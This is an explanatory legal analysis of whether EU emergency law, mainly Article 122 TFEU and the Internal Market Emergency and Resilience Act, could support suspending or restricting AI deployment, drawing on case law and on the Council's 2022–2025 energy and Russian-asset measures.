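# Could EU emergency law restrict AI? Article 122 TFEU and the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

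## How the EU acts in an emergency, and what restricting AI would mean

The European Union (EU) makes binding law for its 27 member states in the fields they have handed over to it. Most of that law takes years to make, but the EU has two general instruments that can work faster in crises that affect the economy. One is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties. It lets the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, adopt emergency measures without the European Parliament. The other is the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA), a regulation that has applied since 29 May 2026 and sets up crisis procedures for the single market.

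Neither Article 122 nor IMERA was written with AI in mind. The Council has used Article 122 mostly for energy shortages, the debt crisis and the pandemic, which also led to IMERA. But the wording of both is fairly open, and a serious AI incident would have economic effects, which raises the question of whether the EU could use either one to stop or limit AI in all its member states at once. The EU's ordinary law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, has its own enforcement powers, so emergency law would matter where those powers are too slow or too narrow. No published legal analysis seems to have applied Article 122 or IMERA to halting AI, so any answer has to come from the wording of the two texts, the case law, and what the Council has done in earlier crises.

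### Conferred powers and the legal basis

The EU may act only where the member states have given it a power in the treaties, whereas a national parliament can usually legislate on anything its constitution does not forbid. The member states keep every power they have not given the EU. Lawyers call this the principle of conferral, and it still applies in an emergency, as Cinnirella (2025) stresses in *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union*.

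The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets out how far these powers extend in each field. The EU alone has power over the customs union and trade policy. It shares power with the member states over the internal market, energy, transport and consumer protection, where the states may legislate only as far as the EU has not. In industry, health protection and civil protection, the EU may only support what the states do and may not harmonise their laws. Economic policy is in a separate category, in which the states keep their powers and coordinate their policies in the Council.

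AI is not on any of these lists, so an EU-wide rule about AI must be based on a field that is. The AI Act is based mainly on the internal market. The argument was that 27 different national AI laws would fragment that market.

An act's legal basis is the treaty article that gives the EU the power to adopt it. It determines what kind of measure the EU may adopt and which procedure it must follow. Article 114, for instance, is the usual basis for single-market law and allows Parliament and the Council together to bring national rules into line with each other. If the institutions choose the wrong article, the Court of Justice can annul the act, so an AI restriction could be struck down even if it were urgent, popular and well drafted. Parliament could itself bring such a case against a Council measure adopted under Article 122, as Mańko points out in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, an April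 2025 briefing for Parliament's members.

### Who does what, and two kinds of act

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals, and with few exceptions the EU can't legislate without one. The Council consists of ministers from the national governments, who decide most matters by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, makes ordinary law jointly with the Council. The Court of Justice interprets the treaties and annuls acts that breach them. The European Council is separate from the Council and brings together the heads of state and government. It passes no laws, but Cinnirella finds that it largely shaped the big decisions of the debt crisis, the 2015 migration crisis and the pandemic before the other institutions gave them legal form.

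In the ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a text, and Parliament and the Council adopt it together as a legislative act. IMERA was adopted this way, and its timeline illustrates the pace. Parliament took its position in April 2024, the Council decided in September, the two presidents signed in October, and the rules began to apply nineteen months later.

A legislative act can empower the Commission or the Council to fill in details (a delegated act) or to apply the law uniformly (an implementing act). Most of the EU's non-legislative acts are of these two kinds. They may not go beyond the framework of the law they rest on, according to *Non-legislative procedures*, an entry in EUR-Lex's glossary.

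The Council adopts a measure under Article 122 directly from the treaty, on a proposal from the Commission and with no parent law above it, so the measure fits neither description. Mańko calls such measures "autonomous executive acts" and concludes that, because they rank equally with legislation, a court cannot review them for conformity with a legislative act, as it could an implementing act. Whether the Council may therefore set the AI Act aside is a harder question. The procedure also weakens democratic control. Parliament has no vote on a measure under Article 122(1), and national parliaments lose their usual chance to object that the matter should be handled nationally. Cinnirella notes that the Council may also deliberate in private.

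Anything the Council or the Commission decides under IMERA during a crisis is an implementing act, so it cannot go beyond the powers in the 2024 regulation. If the regulation contains no power to ban a service, the Council cannot create one during an emergency. Under Article 122, by contrast, the limit is the treaty clause itself, which is much vaguer.

### The two instruments in brief

Article 122(1) allows the Council to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", and to do so "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States". The clause gives one example of such a situation, "severe difficulties" in obtaining certain products. Energy is the only product area it names. Lawyers disagree about how much of an emergency these words require. The Treaty of Rome of 1957 contained an earlier version of the clause, under which the Council had to be unanimous. Article 122(2) allows the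 EU to give financial assistance to a member state in severe difficulties, so it could help a country recover from an AI disaster but could not restrict AI.

IMERA is a framework for keeping goods, services and people moving between member states in a crisis, and for keeping essential supplies available. The Council can activate a vigilance mode when a threat could grow into an emergency within six months, and an emergency mode when a crisis severely disrupts free movement or supply chains. In emergency mode, the Commission may ask firms to prioritise producing or supplying goods that the Council has listed, but firms can refuse, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *EU internal market emergency measures*.

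### The other emergency clauses

The treaty has further emergency clauses, and a reader might expect one of them to suit AI better. Fernández Arribas (2024), in *Regulating European emergency powers*, a policy paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, counts four provisions (Article 122 among them) that enable the EU to act against sudden threats, and finds no general emergency regime behind them. Cinnirella draws the circle differently and is more optimistic, seeing the outline of a coherent system. On either reading, no article allows the EU to declare a state of emergency and then do whatever the danger demands. The clauses deal with particular kinds of trouble:

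- Article 78(3) lets the Council help a member state that faces a sudden inflow of people from outside the EU; it covers asylum and nothing else.
- Article 107(3)(b) lets the Commission approve national subsidies that remedy a serious disturbance in a member state's economy, which frees governments to spend and forbids companies nothing.
- Article 143 provides credit and other assistance for countries outside the euro with balance-of-payments trouble.
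- Article 222, the "solidarity clause", obliges the EU and its members to assist a state after a terrorist attack or a disaster; it is a duty to help, with no express power over private firms.
- Article 347 leaves room for member states to depart from EU rules in war or grave internal disturbance, so the measures it covers are national ones.

Article 66, which is on Fernández Arribas's list but not on this one, concerns capital flows to and from countries outside the EU, and no one has ever invoked it. It allows safeguard measures only if they are "strictly necessary", and for six months at most, whereas the text of Article 122(1) sets no such limits.

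Of all these, Article 222 comes closest to covering an AI emergency. An attack that brought down several power grids could well count as a man-made disaster. A 2014 Council decision on how to apply the clause allows for proposals for exceptional measures that existing instruments do not provide for, and Cinnirella reads this as the point where emergency powers enter. One could try to base an AI restriction on that provision, but it would be a bold reading. The process starts with a member state that considers its own capacities clearly overwhelmed, and there may be no such state while the danger is still only a forecast. The measures exist to support the state that asked for help. No state has ever invoked the clause, so there is no practice to follow. A government lawyer who needed an order binding on private companies would probably turn to Article 122 instead.

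That is roughly what has happened before. Fernández Arribas argues that the lack of a general emergency regime has pushed the institutions into "creative legal engineering", meaning broad readings of the clauses they do have, with the use of Article 122 for the EU's pandemic recovery fund as the best example. The institutions would face the same pressure in an AI crisis.

### Four ways to restrict deployment

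A deployment restriction here means a legal order that bans, suspends or limits the sale, provision or use of AI systems or models. It can take four forms. The definition excludes a ban on training new models, although one of the four forms would also slow training.

A ban on placing a model on the market stops a company from making it available in the EU for the first time. This is the mildest form of restriction for everyone except the developer, because nobody depends on the product yet. It does little about a model already in circulation. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with a copy can keep running it.

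Suspending a running service comes later and causes more disruption. The order requires the provider to cut off European users for some period, so every hospital, bank or software firm that has built the model into its work loses it at the same time. The provider may well be based outside the EU, where enforcement is difficult.

The EU could also leave the model on sale but forbid firms in certain sectors, such as electricity grids or payment systems, from using it. Most of the economy would be unaffected, but inspectors would have to check many firms instead of a handful of providers, and the ban would not address dangers from users it doesn't cover.

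The last form is a limit on the chips or electricity that AI uses, such as a cap on the power data centres may draw for it or on sales of the chips it runs on. This is a blunt tool, because a power cap would slow a harmless model as much as a dangerous one and would not affect a model that serves Europeans from servers on another continent. Its attraction is legal, since energy is the one area that Article 122(1) names. Fernández Arribas lists a 2022 regulation to reduce gas demand among the measures the Council has based on that provision. IMERA offers no such route, because its scope excludes both semiconductors and electricity, according to EUR-Lex's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024).

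### Three test cases

Whether any of these orders would be lawful depends on the facts, and people often use "AI emergency" to mean very different situations. Three hypothetical cases cover most of them.

In the cyberattack case, attackers using AI disrupt power and payments in several member states. The economic damage is clear and already happening. IMERA was written with this kind of event in mind, and its preamble names large-scale cyber attacks alongside forest fires and earthquakes. But suspending the AI model might not stop the attackers, who may be running a copy that nobody can recall. It could also keep the people defending the grid from using the same model to find and fix vulnerabilities.

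In the warning case, credible evidence, perhaps from the developer's own tests or a government institute, shows that a deployed model could cause a catastrophe, but no economic damage has occurred. A suspension might do more good here than in either of the other cases because the catastrophe can still be prevented, but the word "economic" in Article 122(1) is also hardest to satisfy here. The single market has not been disrupted either, though it would be if member states started banning the model one by one, creating the kind of barrier between them that IMERA is meant to prevent.

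In the cut-off case, a foreign provider or its government suddenly withdraws an AI service that European firms depend on. This comes closest to the example in Article 122(1), severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, provided that an online service can count as a product. But the problem would be a shortage of AI, so the obvious response would be to find replacement capacity and share it out. A restriction would make sense only as rationing, through an order that reserves the remaining capacity for hospitals and grid operators and bars less urgent uses until supply recovers.

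## When Article 122 applies: economic difficulty, urgency and solidarity

Any limit on when the Council may use Article 122(1) must come from a few phrases in its single sentence. The treaties' drafters added these phrases at different times, so the history of each phrase is some guide to what it requires.

### How the wording grew

In the Treaty of Rome, the clause was Article 103(2). It allowed the Council to decide unanimously on "measures appropriate to the situation". It did not contain the word "economic" or mention solidarity. A later paragraph extended the procedure to difficulties in the supply of certain products, even if the difficulties were not severe. Once the Council had agreed unanimously on a measure, it could settle the details by qualified majority.

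The 1992 Maastricht Treaty turned this into Article 103a, which required measures to suit the "economic situation". Supply difficulties moved into the main sentence as an example, introduced by "in particular", and the drafters added "severe" before "difficulties". The Council still had to act unanimously until the Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, introduced the qualified majority vote that applies today. Mańko describes the Nice change as a move from qualified majority to unanimity, but that must be a slip, because the Maastricht text in the same briefing already has the Council "acting unanimously". The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, added the "spirit of solidarity" and a reference to energy.

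The most important addition for AI is the word "economic". Under the 1957 wording, a government lawyer could at least have argued that any dangerous situation qualified, although the rest of the article dealt with managing the business cycle. That argument has been much harder to make since Maastricht.

The supply phrase restricts the Council less than it seems to. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposals on Next Generation EU* (2020), an opinion on the pandemic recovery fund, the Council's Legal Service calls the phrase "merely illustrative", so it matters little whether an online AI service is a "product". (EU law usually distinguishes goods from services, though the Court has long treated electricity as a good.) But the Legal Service also treats "severe difficulties", words from that example, as a threshold for every use of the clause. On this reading, any economic difficulty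 can justify a measure if it is roughly as bad as a severe shortage.

The economic difficulty also has to be inside the EU. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, objected to the planned "reparations loan" to Ukraine on this ground, because Article 122 belongs to the part of the treaty on internal policies and refers to solidarity "between Member States". The cause can still lie abroad. The Legal Service points out that the first measures under the article dealt with outside shocks, notably to the oil supply. An AI disaster on another continent would therefore count only through its effect on the member states' economies.

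### Whether there has to be an emergency

The words "emergency" and "urgent" do not appear in Article 122(1), and lawyers disagree about whether to read them in.

The Council's Legal Service argues that the "emergency rationale" of Article 122(2), which provides aid after natural disasters and "exceptional occurrences", also covers Article 122(1), because the two paragraphs make up one article with one purpose. It adds that the Council may not use Article 122(1) to get round the procedures that the treaties lay down for normal times. The resulting test is fairly demanding. An urgent or exceptional situation must lead to severe difficulties in the member states' economies, and ordinary EU measures must be unable to deal with it. The opinion does not bind the Court, but the same office would advise the governments voting on an AI restriction.

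Most scholars take a similar view. Cinnirella counts both paragraphs of Article 122 among the EU's emergency powers. Most assessments of the recovery fund treat paragraph 1 as an emergency clause, explicitly or implicitly, according to *The non-emergency economic policy competence in Article 122(1) TFEU*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*.

The leading dissenter is the legal scholar Merijn Chamon, who wrote a 2023 study of Article 122 for Parliament's constitutional affairs committee. In the passages that Mańko quotes, Chamon calls the wording "very open ended" and notes that it is not confined to crises. The Council needs a reason to use this clause instead of the ordinary one, but urgency is only one possible reason, and always requiring it would deprive the clause of some of its effect. The *Common Market Law Review* article agrees, based on the clause's text, structure, history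 and purpose. It concedes that this reading could give the Council unchecked executive power, and it proposes safeguards.

Past practice gives Chamon's view some support. By 2010 the Council had adopted 137 acts under the old Article 103, including some on farming and fisheries, and it is hard to believe that each responded to an emergency. Chamon also observed on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) that only one of the six pillars of spending financed by the recovery fund was strictly about responding to the crisis. But these examples are evidence of what governments have been willing to do, and the Court may still think they went too far.

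The dispute hardly matters for a sudden AI incident, which would be urgent on any definition, but it would matter a good deal for slow harm. Suppose AI steadily displaced office workers across the EU over five years. That would clearly be an "economic situation", and on Chamon's reading the Council might be able to respond by limiting AI deployment. The Legal Service would presumably answer that five years is plenty of time for ordinary legislation.

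### What the Court has decided

The EU courts have said less than one might expect about when Article 122 applies. In a ruling from the early 1970s that Mańko quotes, the Court of Justice held that the old Article 103 gave the Council "a wide power of discretion", to be used in the common interest. The Council could choose which measures to take, or take none.

*Balkan-Import* (1973) is the more useful case. It concerned charges on farm imports introduced after West Germany let its currency float in 1971. Farm policy had its own legal basis, but using it would have taken time, so the Court accepted Article 103 as a stopgap until the ordinary powers could be used. The Legal Service cites the judgment to support its view that measures must be exceptional and temporary. Chamon's side could reply that urgency may only have excused the Council for bypassing the farm-policy article, so the judgment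 would not make urgency a condition of every measure under the clause.

*Pringle* (2012), a challenge to the euro countries' permanent bailout fund, comes up often in this debate but does little to settle it, because the case was not about when Article 122(1) can be used. According to Mańko, the Court confirmed in passing that Article 122(2) was a proper basis for one-off financial assistance.

The Court of Justice of the European Union may soon give a fuller answer. The constitutional court of Belgium and the High Court of Ireland asked it whether Article 122(1) could support the EU's 2022 levy on the windfall profits of energy companies. In October 2026 Athanasios Rantos, one of the Advocates General who advise the Court, gave his opinion. According to the Court's press release *Advocate General Rantos* (2026), he concluded that it could, because the levy was an "urgent, temporary and proportionate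 economic measure". The judges may disagree, and they have not yet ruled. If they follow Rantos, a measure with all of those qualities will have a secure legal basis. A measure that is not urgent might be as doubtful as before, because the levy was clearly urgent.

### Economic measures and economic aims

Both the situation and the Council's measure must be economic. The Legal Service infers the second requirement from the clause's place in the treaty's chapter on economic policy. It accepts not only spending and lending but also "a mere regulatory framework addressing an economic situation", so an order to private companies is not ruled out just because it involves no payment.

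Calleja, Maxian Rusche and Shipley go further in *EU Emergency* (2024). According to Mańko, they would interpret "economic" broadly, to include non-economic measures with "significant economic consequences". The article gives their personal views, but Daniel Calleja heads the Commission's Legal Service, whose lawyers would vet any proposal for an AI restriction.

The word "appropriate" must narrow this test, presumably to consequences that relieve the economic situation or keep it from getting worse. Otherwise, switching off a widely used AI model could qualify because of the damage it does, since it would have enormous economic consequences, most of them bad. The Council would therefore have to compare the harm that a suspension prevents with the harm it causes.

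The Court judges whether an act has the right legal basis by its aim and content, and where an act has several aims, it normally looks for the main one. Parliament is relying on this test in a case about SAFE, a 2025 programme of defence loans that the Council adopted under Article 122. According to a Council note, Parliament argues that the programme really pursues industrial policy for the defence sector and belongs under Article 173, the treaty's article on industry.

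An AI company could challenge a suspension in much the same way. If the preamble and the Commission's supporting papers focused on loss of life or loss of human control over AI, the company would argue that the measure's true aim was public safety, despite its economic language. Careful drafting would help the Council only up to a point, because the economic harm would have to be real and documented.

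### Solidarity between member states

The courts have given legal content to the reference to solidarity. In *Anagnostakis* (2015), a case about a proposed citizens' initiative to let heavily indebted states refuse repayment, the General Court, the EU's lower court, held that measures under Article 122(1) "must be founded on assistance between the Member States". The Court of Justice upheld this in 2017. Mańko cites the view that the institutions have to weigh the interests of the member states, of the EU as a whole and of others with a stake.

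An order to a private company is not obviously a form of assistance between states. The windfall levy raised a similar problem, since energy companies paid it and each government collected its own share. Rantos nevertheless found enough solidarity in what the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises as "a coordinated effort by the Member States". If he is right, it is enough that all the governments take on a burden together to relieve a common difficulty, even if none of them sends anything to another.

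An AI suspension could meet that standard. Attackers can reach a hosted model through an account in any country, so a state whose power grid is under attack gains little by cutting off the service only at home. It needs other states to do the same, including those that have suffered no harm and would lose a useful tool. The solidarity argument is weaker if every country faces the same danger and would suspend the model for its own sake, because the governments would then be coordinating rather than helping one another. Rantos's wording suggests that coordination would be enough, but *Anagnostakis* leaves more room for doubt.

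### The argument that AI danger qualifies

Put together from these materials, the case for an AI restriction under Article 122(1) has five premises:

1. The danger has created an economic situation inside the EU, as well as a security problem.
2. The difficulties are severe for the economies of member states, and not just for a few firms.
3. The matter is urgent or exceptional, and ordinary EU law cannot deal with it in time.
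4. Restricting AI would relieve those difficulties, and that is the main aim of the measure.
5. The member states are acting together, for the benefit of those in trouble.

Chamon would relax the third premise, and Calleja and colleagues would relax the fourth. Nearly any reading requires the others, though Chamon might accept less than severe difficulties for the second.

In the cyberattack case, the first two premises are easy to establish. Attackers have cut off electricity in several countries, which is a severe difficulty in the supply of energy, the example given in the clause. Shops cannot take payments and wages do not arrive. The Council could satisfy its Legal Service's strict test without relying on the more generous readings.

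The fourth premise is the one that could fail. The economic situation here is the outage, so the Council would need evidence that the attackers depend on the service it wants to suspend. If they rent access to a commercial model, cutting them off might stop the next wave of attacks within hours, but suspending the service would not help the power supply if they run their own copy. A company challenging the order could then argue that the Council had used the blackout as an opportunity to regulate AI.

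The oil shocks are a close precedent for the case in which an AI service from abroad is cut off. The severity of the difficulties depends on how quickly customers can switch. If a rival model can do the same work after a few days of adjustment, the interruption falls short of the threshold. It is more serious if hospitals and banks have built their systems around one provider and no other provider has the capacity to take them on. Solidarity is easy to show here, because sharing out a scarce supply is a form of mutual help.

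But this trigger supports only measures that deal with the shortage, such as rationing. The Council could not use it to ban a model it considered dangerous. The same limit applies to electricity. If data centres drew so much power that households went short, the Council could probably cap their electricity use, but it could not use this trigger to impose a cap when power was plentiful just to slow down AI.

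### Harm that has not happened yet

The warning case is much harder, because the first premise requires an economic situation and the catastrophe is still only a forecast.

Article 122(2) covers a state that is in difficulties or is "seriously threatened" with severe ones, while paragraph 1 does not mention threats. Mańko traces paragraph 2 back to a 1957 clause on the balance of payments, which already covered threatened difficulties. The drafters later revised the wording several times but never added threats to paragraph 1, so a court could well conclude that they meant to leave them out.

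The Council's Legal Service came to a similar conclusion in 2020, when it considered whether the recovery fund could pay for preparations against future health crises. It wrote that Article 122(1) is for "reactive" measures and does not support preventive action against a hypothetical crisis, for which other legal bases are available. But it made an exception for preparedness spending that was clearly related to difficulties that had already appeared, because the pandemic was still going on and new waves might come.

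On this approach, whether a suspension fits the exception depends largely on whether the model has already been used to cause harm. For example, a suspension to prevent a second attack would fit if attackers had already used the model to bring down a payment system. But if nothing had happened anywhere in the EU, the suspension would fall under the general rule, however good the evidence of risk.

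There are reasonable arguments against applying the rule so strictly. Its stated reason is that the EU can use other legal bases to prepare for a crisis that may never come. That makes sense for research programmes and medical stockpiles, which can wait for ordinary legislation, but much less sense for a model that is already running and might cause a disaster next week. It is also hard to call a specific danger hypothetical when testers have demonstrated it.

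The Legal Service's own method also supports applying paragraph 1 to serious threats. The Service insists on reading the two paragraphs together to find an emergency requirement in the first. If paragraph 2 shows what kinds of circumstances the whole article is for, those should include serious threats. Paragraph 2 requires the threat to be one of severe difficulties, but a catastrophe would meet that requirement. One of the commentators Mańko quotes reaches the same conclusion without reading the paragraphs together, describing the clause as a tool for "crisis prevention or mitigation" and the economic situation as one that is problematic "or risks becoming so".

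Or the warning might itself create the economic situation. Once it became public, insurers might refuse to cover firms that used the model, banks might suddenly disconnect it, and some member states might ban it while others did not. The Council could respond to these present economic problems without arguing about the future. But this works only if people know about the danger. A government with secret evidence would have to publish it before the Council could safely act on this basis, and publishing it might cause some of the disruption the government wanted to avoid.

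These arguments probably make a suspension defensible when the evidence is specific and the danger is close. They help less with the "economic" requirement. The pandemic recovery fund dealt with the economic consequences of the pandemic and left the virus to other laws, whereas suspending a dangerous model is more like acting against the virus. This may not matter under the broad test of Calleja and colleagues, since preventing a catastrophe also prevents huge economic losses, but the Court has not adopted that test. For now, the Council would find it easier to justify a suspension after a warning that a model could paralyse the payment system than after a warning that it could help someone make a deadly pathogen, even if the pathogen would kill far more people.

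The Council could make some decisions before any warning arrives. In 2022 it used Article 122 to adopt a standing framework for the supply of medical countermeasures in future health emergencies. Mańko cites lawyers who defend such frameworks on the ground that their powers stay dormant until defined conditions occur. A similar framework for AI could save time by settling in advance what evidence is enough and who assesses it. The doubt about prevention would remain, because someone could still ask the Court whether a danger that had not yet harmed the economy was a lawful condition for activating the powers.

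## What Article 122 has been used to order: spending, caps and prohibitions

Article 122(1) lets the Council adopt "measures" without specifying what kinds. Much of what the Council has done under it involves loans, shared stocks and joint plans, in keeping with the clause's reference to solidarity. Since 2022 it has also taken part of energy companies' revenue, capped gas traders' bids, and forbidden financial institutions to move money belonging to Russia's central bank. The Council clearly believes that the clause allows it to prohibit private activity. No EU court seems to have ruled yet on whether it does, and most of the precedents are much milder than a ban on an AI service would be.

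### Money and savings targets

The largest measures under Article 122 have been for spending and lending. In 2020 the Council used it to set up the €750 billion pandemic recovery fund and SURE, a scheme that lent governments up to €100 billion to subsidise the wages of people who might otherwise have lost their jobs. The SAFE defence loans followed in 2025. A government lawyer could cite all three to show that Article 122 supports very ambitious measures, but none of them imposed burdens or prohibitions on companies.

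During the energy crisis of 2022, Russia was cutting its gas deliveries and Europe could not quickly buy enough gas elsewhere. In August, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/1369* (2022) set member states a target of using 15% less gas until the following March than their average over the previous five years. Compliance was voluntary at first. If a severe shortage threatened, the Council of the European Union could declare an EU-wide alert and make the cut compulsory, according to EUR-Lex's *Coordinated demand-reduction measures for gas*. The Council never declared an alert. The economic reasoning was that an orderly reduction, begun early and shared between countries, would do less damage than a sudden shortage in midwinter.

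Even a compulsory cut would have bound governments, which could choose how to achieve it. One country might pay factories to shut down on cold days, while another might turn down the heating in public buildings. The target would have affected companies only through the measures their own government chose.

Regulation 2022/1854 did something similar for electricity, but part of it was compulsory from the start. The Council adopted it by qualified majority on 6 October 2022 (Vovk 2026, *The uncertainty regarding the price cap levy*). Governments had to cut electricity use by 5% on average during peak hours that winter and aim for a 10% cut overall. Peak hours mattered because gas-fired power stations usually meet the last part of demand and set the price for the whole market, so a small saving at the right time could lower everyone's bills.

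The Council had once intervened further in a particular industry. After the 1973 oil shock, it adopted two directives under the old Article 103 that restricted the use of natural gas and oil products in power stations to save scarce fuel. Under Directive 75/405, for example, a power station running mainly on fuel oil could be built only if the national authorities authorised it first.

### Purchases, permits and medical supplies

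In the summer of 2022, European buyers competing to fill their gas stores pushed up the price for all of them. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2576*, adopted that December, therefore pooled part of their demand. Governments had to make sure that their gas companies submitted at least 15% of the volume needed to meet the country's storage target to a common platform, which then looked for sellers. Companies had to take part, but they did not have to buy the gas on offer. The platform excluded Russian gas. Anyone planning a very large gas purchase also had to tell the Commission beforehand.

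Regulation 2022/2577, from the same month, sped up permits for renewable energy. For instance, authorities had to decide on most solar panels for buildings within three months, and to presume that renewable projects served an overriding public interest when weighing them against nature protection. The economic reason was that every new solar panel or heat pump would reduce the need for gas. This regulation benefited companies and weakened the position of people who might have objected to a project.

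The standing framework for medical supplies, Regulation 2022/2372, has no expiry date. Once the EU has formally recognised a public health emergency, the Council may choose which of the regulation's listed powers to activate, for up to six months at a time. The Commission can then monitor stocks, ask manufacturers about their production capacity, buy on behalf of member states and pay for emergency research. The framework was a response to early 2020, when countries outbid one another for masks and some blocked exports to their neighbours.

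All of these powers are meant to get more of a scarce product to the people who need it. An AI framework on the same pattern could include a way to get information from developers, but nothing in the medical framework would support adding a power to suspend a model.

### Taking revenue from energy companies

Regulation 2022/1854 also took money directly from companies. Wholesale electricity in the EU normally has a single price at any moment, which depends on the most expensive power station needed to meet demand. In 2022 that was often a gas plant, so wind farms, nuclear plants and lignite stations received the same high price without paying for gas. The Council capped what they could keep at €180 per megawatt-hour, and governments had to spend the surplus they collected on helping electricity customers.

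The windfall levy applied to companies in oil, gas, coal and refining. They had to pay at least 33% of the part of their 2022 or 2023 profits that was more than 20% above their recent average, and the Commission expected to raise €25 billion, according to RTTNews' *ExxonMobil sues EU in a move to block energy windfall tax*. Member states could use their own tax instead if it raised comparable revenue. The money was meant to help households and businesses with high energy prices.

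Both measures were expensive for the companies concerned, but neither stopped them from producing or selling anything. The equivalent for AI would be a crisis levy on AI companies, which could help pay for repairs after a cyberattack but would not stop the model used in the attack from running.

### The gas price ceiling

Of the 2022 measures, the gas price ceiling came closest to an outright ban. The TTF is a Dutch trading hub whose prices serve as Europe's benchmark. In August 2022 its gas price rose above €300 per megawatt-hour, well above the world market price of liquefied gas. Many contracts are tied to the TTF price, so the excess spread through the economy. The Council concluded that the benchmark had become misleading and that it needed a way to stop another such spike.

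Regulation 2022/2578 set a ceiling that would apply if the price of gas for delivery in the following month stayed above €180, and at least €35 above a reference price for liquefied gas, for three working days. From the next day, traders could not submit bids more than €35 above the reference price, and exchanges could not accept them. The limit would last at least 20 working days, though the Commission could suspend it if it endangered gas supplies or financial stability.

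Prices fell before the mechanism started, and it was never triggered. That makes it a weaker precedent, because nobody had to obey the ban or had much reason to challenge it in court. Still, the Council approved a prohibition on private trading in advance and let it take effect automatically. An AI regulation could copy that structure, but it would need a trigger as clear as a market price. Test results that suggest a model is dangerous are less clear, because they require judgement and experts may disagree about them.

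The time limits on these measures varied a good deal:

| Measure | Who had to comply | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Gas savings (2022/1369) | Member states | August 2022 to March 2024 |
| Electricity savings (2022/1854) | Member states | December 2022 to March 2023 |
| Revenue cap (2022/1854) | Electricity generators | December 2022 to June 2023 |
| Windfall levy (2022/1854) | Fossil fuel companies | Profits of 2022 and 2023 |
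| Joint gas purchasing (2022/2576) | Gas companies, through their governments | December 2022 to December 2024 |
| Faster permits (2022/2577) | Permit authorities | December 2022 to June 2024, in part to June 2025 |
| Gas price ceiling (2022/2578) | Traders and exchanges | February 2023 to January 2025 |
| Medical supplies (2022/2372) | The Commission, member states and manufacturers | Since 2022, with no end date |
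| Russian asset ban (2025/2600) | Mainly financial institutions | Since December 2025, with no end date |

Some of these dates reflect extensions. The gas savings regulation ran until March 2024 only because the Council extended it (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2022/1369*, 2022). The Council also extended joint purchasing, the price ceiling and some of the permit rules. An AI measure with a short deadline might also be extended.

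### The ban on moving Russian central bank assets

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU used sanctions to freeze about €210 billion belonging to the Russian central bank. Most of it is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other financial institutions. EU governments had to renew the sanctions unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing.

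The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) removed that risk. Adopted on 12 December 2025 under Article 122(1), it prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the bank's assets or reserves, including those held by anyone acting on its behalf. Institutions that hold the assets must manage the accumulating cash separately and report their holdings to the Commission every three months. They may not pay any Russian claim for compensation over the ban, and any judgment Russia wins over the ban is unenforceable in the EU.

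The Council describes the ban as temporary, but the regulation has no end date. It sets three conditions, and Russia must meet all of them before the ban ends:

- Russia stops its war of aggression against Ukraine.
- Russia pays Ukraine enough in reparations to allow reconstruction without economic or financial harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions have "objectively ceased" to pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the EU economy.

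The Council would then amend the regulation, on a proposal from the Commission, to wind the ban down in an orderly way. The Commission has to review the ban every year, first by 31 December 2026. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) describes the assets as temporarily but "possibly indefinitely" immobilised. Under the sanctions, one government could end the freeze by doing nothing, but now it would have to persuade the Commission to propose ending it and a qualified majority of the Council to agree.

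The Council gives a long economic justification in the preamble. It says that economic growth in the typical member state was 1.9 percentage points lower in 2022–2023 than forecast before the war, and that governments spent more than €365 billion cushioning the effect of energy prices. It argues that Russia, whose budget is under strain, would spend any money it recovered on the war, and that a longer war would require more European spending. It adds that Russia could also step up its sabotage, drone flights and cyberattacks inside the EU, which would cause further economic damage.

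The Council prohibited access to money because an attacker could use it to cause economic harm, and much the same reasoning would support suspending an AI model to cut attackers off from it. The link to harm might even be more direct for a model, since an attacker has to spend money on weapons or people before it does any damage, but could use a model to help find a way into a power company's network within hours.

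The regulation is also partly preventive. The ban remains in place as long as a transfer "poses, or threatens to pose" serious economic difficulties, although Article 122(1) does not mention threats. But the Council was responding to a war that had been harming the European economy for almost four years, so it did not have to defend a ban based entirely on a forecast, as it would in the warning case.

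### Whether the asset ban is really a sanction

Twenty-five member states voted for the regulation, while Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. Under the usual sanctions procedure, either could have blocked it. Article 215 of the treaty lets the Council restrict economic relations with a foreign country by qualified majority, but only after a foreign-policy decision that normally requires unanimity. The regulation needed no such decision because, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, it does not rest on the treaty's sanctions provisions.

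Critics object to this. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the permanent freeze is still mainly a matter of foreign policy, and that the Council therefore exceeded the powers the member states gave the EU. It adds that the frozen assets serve as security for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. If the Council chose the wrong legal basis, that security may be hard to enforce.

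The regulation's content gives the critics considerable support. It targets the central bank of a hostile state, covers assets that sanctions had already frozen and, as Mayer Brown points out, largely repeats the reporting duties in those sanctions. Two of its three conditions for ending the ban concern Russia's conduct towards Ukraine. Its most obvious practical effect was that Hungary and Slovakia could no longer veto the freeze.

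The Council answers that the regulation aims to prevent serious damage to the EU economy, which is a proper aim for Article 122. It says in the preamble that the regulation does not affect its power to adopt sanctions under foreign-policy rules, so the two can coexist. It also argues that the ban is reversible and does not change the bank's ownership of its assets. A measure can have an economic aim even if it affects another country, and the war does have real economic costs. But the Court would have to decide whether the economic aim is the main one, and that seems uncertain.

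The Russian central bank went to the General Court on 27 February 2026 to challenge the regulation blocking its assets, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). The bank argues that the Council bypassed Article 215 by acting without unanimity. It also says the regulation violates its property rights, its access to justice and the immunity of states and their central banks.

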